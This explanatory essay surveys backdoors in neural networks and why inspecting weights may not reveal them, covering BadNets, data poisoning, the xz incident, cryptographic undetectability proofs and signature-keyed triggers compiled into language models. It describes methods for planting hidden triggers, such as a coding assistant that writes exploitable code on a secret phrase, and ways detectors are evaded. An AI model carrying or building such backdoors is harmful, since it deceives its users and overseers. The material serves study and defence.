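# Theoretical limits on detecting hidden backdoors by inspecting neural network weights

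## Backdoors in neural networks and the case for public inspection

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On other inputs the model behaves much as an honestly trained one would, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Anyone who downloads a model made by strangers therefore has reason to ask whether inspecting it could. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for two simple kinds of network, no efficient program can tell a backdoored model from a clean one under standard cryptographic assumptions, even if the program can read every weight.

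That result runs against the common expectation that publishing something lets the public check it. The expectation comes from software, where it holds up fairly well.

### Weights

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label. It works in layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced this kind of attack, give the standard formula for one layer:

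a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Layer i takes the numbers a_{i−1} from the layer before it, multiplies them by a grid of weights w_i, adds numbers b_i called biases, and passes each result through a simple fixed function φ. For example, a unit that receives the numbers 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −0.3 and a bias of 0.1, computes 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.8 before applying φ. People usually count the biases among the weights. The weights and the architecture (the number of layers, their widths, and the choice of φ) together determine everything the network computes.

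A training program, not a person, chooses the weights. It typically starts from random values, then compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating these two steps a very large number of times.

Neural networks are hard to inspect mainly because a single weight means nothing by itself. Programmers write source code for other programmers to read, with names, comments and explicit conditions, so a reviewer can point to the line that opens the session when the password matches. In a network, recognising a stop sign depends on a great many weights, and the same weights also help recognise other things. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, describe this as the lack of a clear semantic link between a model's weights and its behaviour. Size is a lesser problem, because a computer can read the weights quickly,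 although a person reading one per second, day and night, would need about 220 years to get through a language model with seven billion weights, which is a small model by 2026 standards.

### Backdoor and trigger

Gu and colleagues built a classifier for US street signs that labelled stop signs as speed limit signs when a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, was on them. On clean photographs its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A customer who checked the model on their own test photographs would accept it, because none would show the sticker. After the researchers retrained the model to recognise Swedish signs, the backdoor still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average whenever the trigger was in the picture.

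The backdoor works like two networks side by side, where one classifies signs and the other detects only the sticker and overrides the first when the sticker is present. An inspector would immediately notice a second network. But as Gu and colleagues point out, the customer usually specifies the architecture, so the attacker has to build the sticker detector into the weights of the one permitted network, where nothing distinguishes it from the rest.

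In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code until the prompt contains a certain odd string of words, then write code with an exploitable flaw. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that standard evaluations can miss this kind of backdoor. As with the test photographs, they miss it because nobody running the evaluation thinks to include the trigger.

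Someone has to plant a backdoor, but a model can also misbehave without one. Image classifiers that nobody sabotaged still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, carefully computed changes. Gu and colleagues treat these as bugs.

### Three ways in

The best-known way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the wrong answer, and the model learns the association through normal training. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's systems, because large models learn from text collected on the public web, where anyone can post. Poisoning can also take little time and data. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten poisoned examples and about an hour to make an open-weight model write vulnerable code, though the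 report mentions no trigger.

A second route is to tamper with the training run. The attacker can leave the data clean and change the training code, its settings, or the random numbers it draws. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the training algorithm runs faithfully on the given data, and the attacker tampers only with its random numbers.

The attacker can also edit the weights directly once training has finished. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this can insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data. When the trigger was present, their edited image classifiers gave the attacker's chosen output at least 96% of the time across four datasets.

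These routes leave different evidence for an inspector. Poisoning the data leaves poisoned documents in the training set, and tampering with the code may leave a suspicious line in the training program. Editing the weights directly leaves no trace in the data or the code, so publishing both in full would not reveal the backdoor, which exists only in the weights. The attacker in this case could be the developer, an employee, or a stranger who downloads a popular model, alters it, and posts the copy on a site that looks like the original.

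### Many eyes

The argument for public inspection has a well-known first source in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay by the programmer Eric Raymond. He tried to explain how volunteers scattered over the world had built a reliable operating system. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Torvalds objected to an early wording, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder than understanding it.

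Raymond explained the slogan in a section he wrote three years later, included in the 2002 text of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. Users who cannot see the source report only surface symptoms and leave out details a developer needs, while users who can see it can point to the line that looks wrong. A subtle bug may also have many paths leading back from symptom to cause, some easy to follow and some very hard. If many people each try a different path, one of them will probably find an easy one.

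All of this assumes that the source is readable text, that its changes are recorded, and that anyone can rebuild the program. Public projects keep their code in a repository that records the author and date of every change, so a reviewer can read just the lines that changed last week instead of rereading all the code. Rebuilding matters because people review source code but computers run the compiled program, and a developer could publish harmless source code alongside a malicious program. With "reproducible builds", an outsider can check for this by compiling the published source in a controlled way and comparing the result, bit by bit, with the distributed program.

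The argument for public inspection has critics even when applied to code. Zingg and colleagues cite an empirical comparison that found no significant difference in the number or severity of vulnerabilities between open and closed software. They also cite cases of flaws that remained in public code for years.

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 a deliberate attack tested the case for public inspection. The target was xz, a data compression package that a great deal of Linux software relies on. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* recounts that one volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In May 2022 several accounts, now widely thought to be fakes, berated him for responding slowly to contributions, and he later gave a larger role to a helper who used the name Jia Tan. Tan gained the right to change the code and used it to plant a backdoor. The backdoor would have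 let the attacker run any code on a machine whose OpenSSH server (the program through which administrators log in remotely) loaded the xz library.

Freund (2024) disclosed the attack on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, and showed that most of the malicious code was in the public repository, scrambled inside two files disguised as test data. The line that started the unpacking was not in the repository, only in the release tarballs, the source code archives from which Linux distributors build their packages.

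Andres Freund found the xz backdoor while running small benchmarks, not by reading its code. Commenting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, a discussion on LWN, he explained that he was quieting the machine so that background activity would not disturb his timings. He saw that OpenSSH processes were using a surprising amount of processor time, although the login attempts they handled were failing immediately because of wrong user names. When he profiled the program, much of the time went to the xz library, in code that the profiler could not match to any named function. He then recalled that a few weeks earlier, after some package updates, his automated tests of the Postgres database had produced an odd complaint from valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. His disclosure reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the backdoor was installed and 0.807 seconds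 after. When another commenter supposed that a slow login had given the attack away, Freund replied that he had not noticed it while logging in, and that finding the backdoor had taken "a lot of coincidences".

The three conditions did not prevent the backdoor. The text was readable except for the harmful part, which was binary data. The changes were visible, but no reviewer stopped them. Rebuilding would have helped only if someone had built from the repository and compared the results, because a rebuild from the tarball would have reproduced the backdoor. LWN asks why projects ship tarballs whose contents differ from their repositories.

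After the discovery, openness helped people analyze the backdoor quickly. By the time Freund posted his message, Florian Weimer had isolated the injected code, Vegard Nossum had written a script to check whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable, and Freund had followed the program's execution to the point where the backdoor took over a step of the login check. LWN writes that the affair can be seen as proof of the community's strength, of its luck, or of both. The episode fits Torvalds's version of the law better than Raymond's, because one person found the problem from a symptom and many people then understood it within hours.

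### Which conditions published weights meet

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from fully open models, whose developers also release the code and training data. Most well-known downloadable models, including Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, are open-weight. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 are fully open.

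Neither kind meets the readability condition. Weights are unreadable for the reasons given above. The training data of a fully open model consists of readable documents, but a poisoner may need only a few of them to plant a backdoor. Zingg and colleagues say the data is too vast for people or automated tools to search in the depth required.

The public can track changes to a model's weights only to a limited extent. Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. But even a short stretch of training usually alters nearly all the weights, so comparing two checkpoints yields billions of small differences rather than the few suspicious lines that a comparison of source code might reveal. Users can also compare a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. This exposes a doctored copy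 on a look-alike site, but not a backdoor the developer planted before computing the hash.

Large models cannot be verified the way programs can, by rebuilding them and comparing the result with the original bit by bit. Almost no outsider can afford to retrain a large model, and current training is not deterministic, so even an honest second run with the same data and code gives different weights. Researchers have proposed ways to prove how a model was trained, but Zingg and colleagues judge none of them practical yet for the largest models.

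Freund noticed the xz backdoor because its extra code used processor time, causing a half-second delay. In a neural network with a fixed architecture, a backdoor adds no code. The computer performs essentially the same multiplications whatever the weights are, so the backdoor causes no such delay.

Openness still helps in some ways. The training pipeline is ordinary code, so the many-eyes argument applies to it. Someone who runs a downloaded model also knows that nobody can quietly swap it for another. Zingg and colleagues nonetheless conclude that open data and weights do "not meaningfully help" in detecting poisoned models. That seems a little strong, since their own survey credits some weight-based detectors with real success, but they are right that public inspection doesn't help when nobody can interpret what is published.

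### Efficient programs and hard problems

Perhaps a program could inspect the weights instead. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company plants a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, such as in the last digits of the requested amount, turns a refusal into an approval, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank has the complete model and can run any test program on it that finishes in polynomial time.

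A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. For an input of size n = 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps per second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰, which would keep the same computer running for some 40 trillion years. Doubling the input size to 200 makes the first method eight times slower and the second about 10³⁰ times slower, so no plausible improvement in hardware would make the second practical.

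Trying every possible trigger is slow. If a trigger is five words long and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ candidates. An inspector who could test a billion of them every second would need around ten million years, and each additional word would multiply that time by 50,000. However, the weights might contain a shortcut that lets an inspector find the trigger without testing the candidates one by one.

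Polynomial time is only a rough standard for what is practical. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use, and the definition concerns how running time grows with input size, so it does not determine whether a method is practical at a particular size. Cryptographers use this standard because it is generous to the inspector, counting even very slow methods as feasible. A proof that no polynomial-time program succeeds therefore applies to every practical method, including ones nobody has invented, once the model is large enough.

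To show that no fast method exists for detecting a backdoor, one needs a problem that has no fast solution, but no suitable problem has been proved to be that hard. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product appears to be very hard. Much of the encryption on the internet has depended on this difficulty for decades, yet nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. Such a belief is called a hardness assumption. It is based on the repeated failure of capable people with strong motives to break it. It also depends on the type of computer, since a large enough quantum computer could factor such products quickly. This is one reason cryptographers have turned to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. In hundreds of dimensions, short distances in a lattice are hard to find, and nobody knows a fast quantum method for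 finding them.

The proofs about backdoors rely on this difficulty through an argument called a reduction. They show how any fast program that tells backdoored models from clean ones could be used to solve the hard problem quickly. If the hard problem has no fast solution, then no such program exists.

One of the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on lattice problems being hard in the worst case, meaning only that no fast method solves every instance. Another relies on the hardness of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. The second assumption is stronger because the problem must be hard for instances drawn at random. A fast algorithm for either problem would remove the guarantee only from the backdoor that depends on it.

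## What "undetectable" means

A proof that no fast program can tell backdoored models from clean ones requires definitions of both kinds of model and of what counts as telling them apart. Goldwasser and colleagues gave these definitions in 2022. Before then, researchers had mostly called a backdoor "undetectable" if it got past the detectors they had tried.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The definitions rest on three procedures. Train is honest training. It takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h, which in the simplest case gives one of two answers, −1 or +1 (refuse or approve, for the bank). Backdoor is the attacker's replacement for Train. It takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret, the backdoor key bk. The attacker uses Activate later, once the bank has put the model to work. Given an input x and the key, Activate returns an altered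 input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

In words, x′ lies within a distance γ of x, and the model gives it the opposite answer, as with the bank's altered loan applications. The small change is the trigger, and it may differ from one input to the next, unlike the sticker on the stop sign. All three procedures run in time polynomial in a number n, called the security parameter. This parameter is roughly like the length of a password, in that the attacker picks a larger n to make the secret harder to break, provided the inputs are large enough to carry it.

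Undetectability is an additional condition. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. Both procedures make random choices, so each produces a distribution over possible classifiers, with some more probable than others. The definition compares these two distributions.

A backdoored model must be about as accurate as a clean one, because otherwise the inspector could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy. Triggered inputs must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary data.

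### What the inspector can see

In the black-box version of the definition, the inspector can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In the white-box version, the inspector has the model's full description, including every weight and connection. Security papers often use these terms for the attacker's access, but here they describe the inspector's. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which the inspector sees only averages such as the error rate, but they prove no results with it.

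*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives a crude example of how black-box and white-box undetectability differ. A model checks the least significant digits of each input for a fixed password and, if the password is there, gives whatever answer the attacker wants. An inspector with black-box access would have to guess the password, which is hopeless if it is long and random, but an inspector with white-box access can read it in the model's description.

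The crude backdoor is also weak because anyone who learns the password, for instance by buying one doctored loan application, can use it on any other input. A backdoor without this weakness is non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues define the property by comparing two outsiders, one who has only the model and one who can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as polynomial time allows. Each tries to produce a new pair of nearby inputs that get opposite answers, and returning a triggered input received on request does not count. The backdoor is non-replicable if the requests improve the outsider's chances by no more than a negligible amount. The definition has to be comparative because many ordinary models have adversarial examples, so an outsider might succeed without any requests.

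Hiding a backdoor is a separate problem from preventing others from using it. Of the 2022 constructions, the one based on digital signatures is non-replicable but hidden only from black-box inspectors, while the lattice-based one is hidden even from white-box inspectors but is easy to copy. Its Activate algorithm adds the same key to every input, so subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals the key.

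### Distinguishing advantage and total variation distance

Let A be a test that reads a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its distinguishing advantage is

| Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |

where Pr is the probability over the random choices of the training procedure and of the test. A scanner that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85. One that flags every model has an advantage of 0, and so does one that flips a coin.

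Researchers can measure a particular detector's advantage. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) ran three published detectors on their own backdoored image classifiers and found a mean advantage of 0.12. This result doesn't prove that the backdoors are undetectable, because a proof would have to cover every polynomial-time detector.

Goldwasser and colleagues require the advantage to be negligible, which means that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fixed power. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n³ is not. The standard is this strict because an inspector with many models from the same source can run the test on each and combine the results. With an advantage of ε, roughly 1/ε² models are enough for reliable detection. If ε is negligible, no feasible number of models is enough.

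An inspector with unlimited computing power is a different matter, and total variation distance measures what that inspector could do. For two distributions with densities ρ₀ and ρ₁, it is

d_TV = ½ ∫ |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx

Suppose there were only three possible models. Honest training produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the attacker's procedure with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The probabilities differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.1. The best possible test flags only the last model, which gives an advantage of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The total variation distance always equals the largest advantage that any test can have, however long it takes to run.

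A backdoor is statistically undetectable if this distance shrinks towards zero. It is computationally undetectable if every fast test fails, even if the distance is as large as 1. For example, suppose Train always returns classifiers with no adversarial examples, while Backdoor returns classifiers in which every input has one. No model could come from both procedures, so the distance is 1. An inspector with unlimited time could tell the models apart by trying every small change to an input, but a fast inspector might not be able to. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that this makes it hard to certify a finished classifier as robust, because a perfectly robust model and one that the attacker can fool on any input could look the same to every fast test.

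Statistical undetectability is the stronger guarantee against an inspector with unlimited computing power. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) requires only that the statistical distance between clean and backdoored networks shrink, not that it become negligible. The paper proves that a fast test can detect its own construction with an advantage of at least the order of √(m/n), where the network's first layer has n inputs and m outputs. If n is 10,000 times m, this lower bound is on the order of one in a hundred. By the strict 2022 standard, the backdoor would count as detectable. So small an advantage is almost useless to an inspector with a single model, but it could matter to someone examining thousands from one supplier.

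### Why one model is not enough

Both kinds of undetectability compare ranges of models. An inspector usually has one file, and neither definition says anything about one file taken alone.

Even the honestly trained networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, and no efficient algorithm can find those pairs. The attacker's version contains such pairs too, but the attacker knows how to produce them. Since the honest and backdoored weights have nearly the same distribution, honest training could have produced almost any file the attacker might publish, with nearly the same probability. Whether a model is backdoored therefore depends on the file's history and on whether somebody holds a key, and the weights do not contain that information.

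The comparison also depends on what counts as honest training. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest developers scramble every network before release, using a cryptographic technique called obfuscation. An inspector who expected ordinary weights might notice the scrambling at once and still learn nothing about a backdoor, because under that assumption clean models are scrambled too. There is no agreed range of clean weights for pre-trained classifiers, so Choudhary and colleagues construct their own clean reference distribution, a choice open to dispute.

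### Backdoor strength

A backdoor can be undetectable and still be of little use to its owner. Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength to capture whether a backdoor gives its owner any power that other people lack.

With these backdoors, the key holder can change an input greatly while barely changing the output, whereas the bank's backdoor lets a small change flip the answer. A system that matches images by comparing outputs would then accept two very different images as a match. From any starting input, the key holder can always find a very different one whose output is within a distance δ₀ of the original output. No efficient outsider can find even one such pair of inputs with outputs within δ₁ of each other, except with negligible probability. The backdoor's strength is the ratio δ₁/δ₀, and the backdoor is meaningful only if this ratio exceeds 1. If the key holder always gets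 within 0.001 and outsiders cannot get within 0.5, the strength is 500.

The word "efficient" is essential, even for a statistically undetectable backdoor, because an outsider with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility. No backdoor would then have a strength above 1.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse how well an outsider could fool the model without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 has a strength below 1, which means anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for that model than the key provides. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, but the key gives no advantage in fooling the model.

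### Deciding, finding, recognising, removing

People use "detecting a backdoor" to mean deciding whether a model is backdoored, finding the trigger, recognising a triggered input, or removing the backdoor. The undetectability proofs concern only the first of these. Success or failure at one task does not imply the same result at the others.

With a signature-based backdoor, deciding whether a network is backdoored, finding a trigger and recognising a triggered input can differ greatly in difficulty. A digital signature is a code attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret key can produce it, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The backdoored network contains the checking procedure, and its output changes when an input carries a valid signature. An inspector who reads the weights may well notice this procedure, so deciding that the network is backdoored can be easy.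 Finding a trigger is infeasible because it would require forging a signature. Once the inspector has located the procedure and its public key, they can easily recognise a triggered input by running the same check.

A backdoor can be disabled without first determining whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on randomly perturbed copies of each input and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, the trigger stops working. But more noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

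An inspector can find a trigger and still fail to remove the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) draws this distinction in its title. A trigger meant for real use has to survive image compression and resizing, so the model must respond to many slightly different versions of it. Blocking only the version the inspector found leaves the others working.

Some detectors use trigger inversion to decide whether a model has a backdoor. As Choudhary and colleagues describe it, Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest change that pushes inputs into that class, and flags the model if one class needs a suspiciously small change. This works only if no class in a clean model can be reached with such a small change.

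### Adversarial examples that nobody planted

Adversarial examples in ordinary classifiers make a hard case for the definitions. A model that has them can meet every condition even though nobody has planted a backdoor. Suppose a two-class image classifier has plenty of adversarial examples. Let Backdoor be an exact copy of Train, let the key be the model's own weights (Goldwasser and colleagues allow the key to include a description of the model), and let Activate be any standard program for computing adversarial examples. Activate then does what the definition requires on every input where that program succeeds with a small enough change. No test can tell Backdoor from Train, because they are the same procedure. The supposed backdoor is also non-replicable, since triggered examples do not help an outsider who can already compute them.

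The 2022 definitions are therefore too broad on their own. Requiring a strength above 1 excludes this case, because in it the key holder can do nothing that an outsider cannot.

Goldwasser and colleagues recognize that their backdoors resemble natural adversarial examples, but they give four reasons why the two differ. Some of these reasons are stronger than others.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* points out that an attacker can plant a backdoor even if honest training is guaranteed to produce no adversarial examples. This is true of its signature-based construction, which works with any training procedure but hides the backdoor only from black-box inspectors. Its white-box proofs cover particular shallow networks, and the paper acknowledges that this kind of learning is "not impervious to natural adversarial examples". So nobody has shown that honest training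 of those networks is guaranteed to produce no adversarial examples.

They also argue that anyone can exploit a natural adversarial example, while a backdoor needs a secret key. This is again true of the signature-based backdoor, but not of the lattice-based one, because its strength is below 1. With the lattice-based backdoor, an outsider needs the key to reproduce the attacker's particular change, but can fool the model without it.

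Planted backdoors and natural adversarial examples differ in origin, but a client could not separate them in a finished model by verifying that the developer ran the prescribed training program. An attacker could still plant a backdoor through the random numbers used in training, and natural adversarial examples survive verified training too. If the client also certified the random numbers, that would keep out the planted backdoor but not the natural examples.

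Their remaining reason is that using a backdoor takes a smaller change to the input than a natural adversarial example does. For an input of d numbers, they put the change at about d^ε for a backdoor, where ε is a small positive constant, and about √d for a natural adversarial example. With d at one million and ε at 0.1, that is roughly 4 against 1,000. But the √d figure comes from theorems showing that a typical input lies at most about that far from a point where the answer changes, so a natural adversarial example could be much closer. For the lattice-based model, people without the key can find smaller changes than the key produces. An inspector therefore should not rely much on this comparison.

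The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples by another criterion. A backdoor's trigger works on any input and in any poisoned model, whereas an attacker usually has to compute an adversarial example for a particular input. This criterion fits the yellow sticker but not the signature-based backdoor, where the attacker needs a new signature for each message. It also doesn't exclude all vulnerabilities that arise naturally. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) hypothesizes that "natural backdoors", which an attacker could exploit through one fixed change to the input, are widespread in models trained on clean data by standard methods.

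*EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round of TrojAI, a competition in scanning models for backdoors, had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from injected ones. These led to many false alarms. If a model has to separate two similar species of bird, a small patch with a strong feature of one species may be enough to make the model mistake the other for it. Trigger size doesn't reliably distinguish natural backdoors from injected ones, since natural triggers can be small and injected ones large.

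A backdoor then differs from a naturally occurring trigger only in that somebody planted it and, in the stronger constructions, somebody holds a secret that lets them do what others can't. A scanner that looks only for small, effective triggers does not test for either difference.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Even a scanner with a large advantage can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones, and suppose one model in 1,000 on a download site is backdoored. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 4,995. Of its 5,085 alarms, 90 are right:

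90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

On a test set where half the models were backdoored, about 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be right, so a good competition score is weak evidence of performance on a public site. If only one model in 1,000 were backdoored, the scanner would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, more than fifty times lower than its current rate, for half its alarms to be right. If it instead flagged 40% of clean models, as a scanner misled by every natural backdoor in the TrojAI round might have done, only about 0.2% of its alarms would be right at that same rate of backdoors.

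The scanner is more useful for the models it passes. It misses 10 backdoored models and clears 94,905 clean ones, so the chance that a passed model is backdoored falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. An undetectable backdoor removes that benefit too. A test that flags 5% of clean models would flag almost exactly 5% of the backdoored ones, so the chance of a backdoor would stay at about 1 in 1,000 whether or not the test flagged the model.

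## Backdoors that only a secret key can trigger

The signature-based construction of Goldwasser and colleagues puts enough information into the network to check a trigger but not enough to make one. If the trigger were a fixed password, an inspector could read it in the weights.

### Digital signatures

A signer generates a secret signing key sk and a linked verification key vk, which can be public. To sign a message m, the signer combines it with sk to produce a string of bits σ, the signature. Anyone can then run a check on vk, m and σ that either accepts or rejects the signature. The signature depends on the whole message, so a signature copied from one message to a different one fails the check.

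RSA, one of the oldest schemes, works like this on a small scale. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the secret key be 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after division by 33. Since 4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, the signature is 16. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, and the remainder is the message again. A forger could work out the secret 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. That is easy here, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. (Real schemes also put the message through a hash function first, because in the toy version a forger could pick any signature and compute the message it fits.)

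Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a strict notion of security called strong unforgeability. The forger knows vk and can have the signer sign polynomially many messages of its choice. It wins by producing a valid message-signature pair that the signer did not supply. The message can be meaningless, and a new signature on a message the signer has already signed also counts. A scheme is strongly unforgeable if no polynomial-time forger wins with more than negligible probability.

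Signature schemes exist as long as there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is a weaker assumption than the hardness of lattice problems or planted clique. If someone broke one signature scheme, an attacker could use a different one in the next model.

### From a checksum to a signature

The 2022 paper starts with a backdoor that uses no cryptography. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and secretly picks odd or even for each group. An input passes the check if the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches the attacker's pick. Any given input passes by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make it pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. A switch at the end of the network outputs the original classifier's answer if the check fails and the attacker's choice, set by the sign of one further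 number, if it passes. With n = 128 and an image of a million numbers, the attacker changes at most 129 signs.

This backdoor works, but anyone who reads the network, or collects enough triggered inputs, can learn to use it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a signature check. The backdoored classifier h̃ treats its input as three pieces (w, y, σ), where w is the bulk of the input, y is a single bit, and σ is as long as a signature. If h is the original classifier, then

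h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y) under vk

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker keeps w unchanged, sets y to 0 to get the output +1 or to 1 to get −1, signs (w, y) with sk, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, where n is the length of the signature in bits. The attacker can add this backdoor to any classifier without its training data, and the model never contains sk.

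The input needs room for a signature, and photographs have plenty, but an ordinary loan application has too little. In Ed25519, a widely used scheme, signatures are 512 bits long. The last digit of a number on the application can carry a little over three bits, so the attacker would need about 155 such digits.

### Why nobody can find a differing input

Suppose a program T reads all of h̃ and, reasonably often, finds an input on which h̃ and h disagree. They can disagree only where σ is a valid signature, so T could be used to forge signatures. A forger would build a stranger's public key vk into any classifier and run T on the result. Any differing input that T finds would contain a valid signature that the stranger never made. If the signature scheme is unforgeable, no such T exists. This holds even though T can read every weight, because the forger needs only vk to build h̃.

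The backdoor is black-box undetectable because h̃ returns exactly the same outputs as h until the inspector submits an input with a valid signature. The inspector's distinguishing advantage is therefore at most the probability of finding a valid signature, which is negligible.

By the same reasoning, the backdoored model is practically as accurate as the original on the bank's test data or any other data that somebody can feasibly gather. If ordinary loan applications contained valid signatures more than negligibly often, anyone could forge signatures by collecting applications.

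### What one triggered input is worth

An applicant who buys one approval holds a valid signature on one application. The applicant can resubmit that application, but changing the name or income changes w, which makes the signature invalid. Changing y to turn the approval into a refusal also makes it invalid.

To prove that the signature-based backdoor is non-replicable, Goldwasser and colleagues consider an outsider who has collected many triggered inputs and then produces a new pair of nearby inputs that the model answers in opposite ways. If the pair includes a valid signature that the outsider did not receive, the outsider has forged it, which happens with negligible probability. If the pair does not depend on a signature, it exploits an ordinary weakness of the classifier, and the outsider could have found it without the collected inputs. The outsider could generate a fresh pair of keys,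 put the new verification key into a copy of the model, and make any number of triggered inputs for that copy to use instead. A pair found this way also fools the original model because it depends on neither key.

This protects the attacker's business and limits how far the damage spreads, since a leaked trigger does not let everyone else use the backdoor. But a defender with only black-box access who catches and blocks one triggered application stops only that application. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) point out that the 2022 results concern extracting a trigger from a model, so they do not rule out recognising one when it arrives as input.

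### How far guessing gets

An inspector can always guess. Suppose a trigger depends on a secret of 128 random bits, and the inspector has copied the check out of the network and can run it 10¹² times a second. Ten years is about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds, which allows about 3.2 × 10²⁰ guesses, or 2⁶⁸. There are 2¹²⁸ possible secrets, so the chance of hitting the right one is

2⁶⁸ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁰

or about one in 10¹⁸. A billion inspectors working at that speed for ten years would together have about a one in a billion chance. At the same speed, a single inspector could try every three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words in about two minutes.

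Trigger inversion searches more systematically, making small changes to an input and keeping the ones that push the output in the right direction. This works only if a nearly correct trigger affects the output differently from a completely wrong one. A signature with 511 of its 512 bits correct fails just as random noise does, so the output doesn't show which changes bring the input closer to a valid signature.

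### Unelicitable backdoors in language models

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 work puts cryptographic functions directly into the weights as compiled modules. Compiling translates a written procedure into weights that carry it out, so the model does not have to learn it from examples.

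The claim is that no polynomial-time attacker can elicit the hidden behaviour without the secret key, even with white-box access. This covers handwritten prompts, automated prompt search and searches guided by the weights. Experiments can support the claim but cannot establish it, because the failure of some attacks doesn't rule out the success of others. A successful attack would have to break the underlying cryptographic hardness assumption or find a mistake in the compiled circuit that implements the cryptography.

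Eggen and colleagues add that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, which would require its weights to look like those of an honestly trained model. Unelicitability concerns only the inputs that an outsider can find. An honestly trained model would not be expected to contain a compiled cryptographic module, so an inspector might conclude that something is wrong with the model without ever seeing it misbehave.

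### A signature check beside an image classifier

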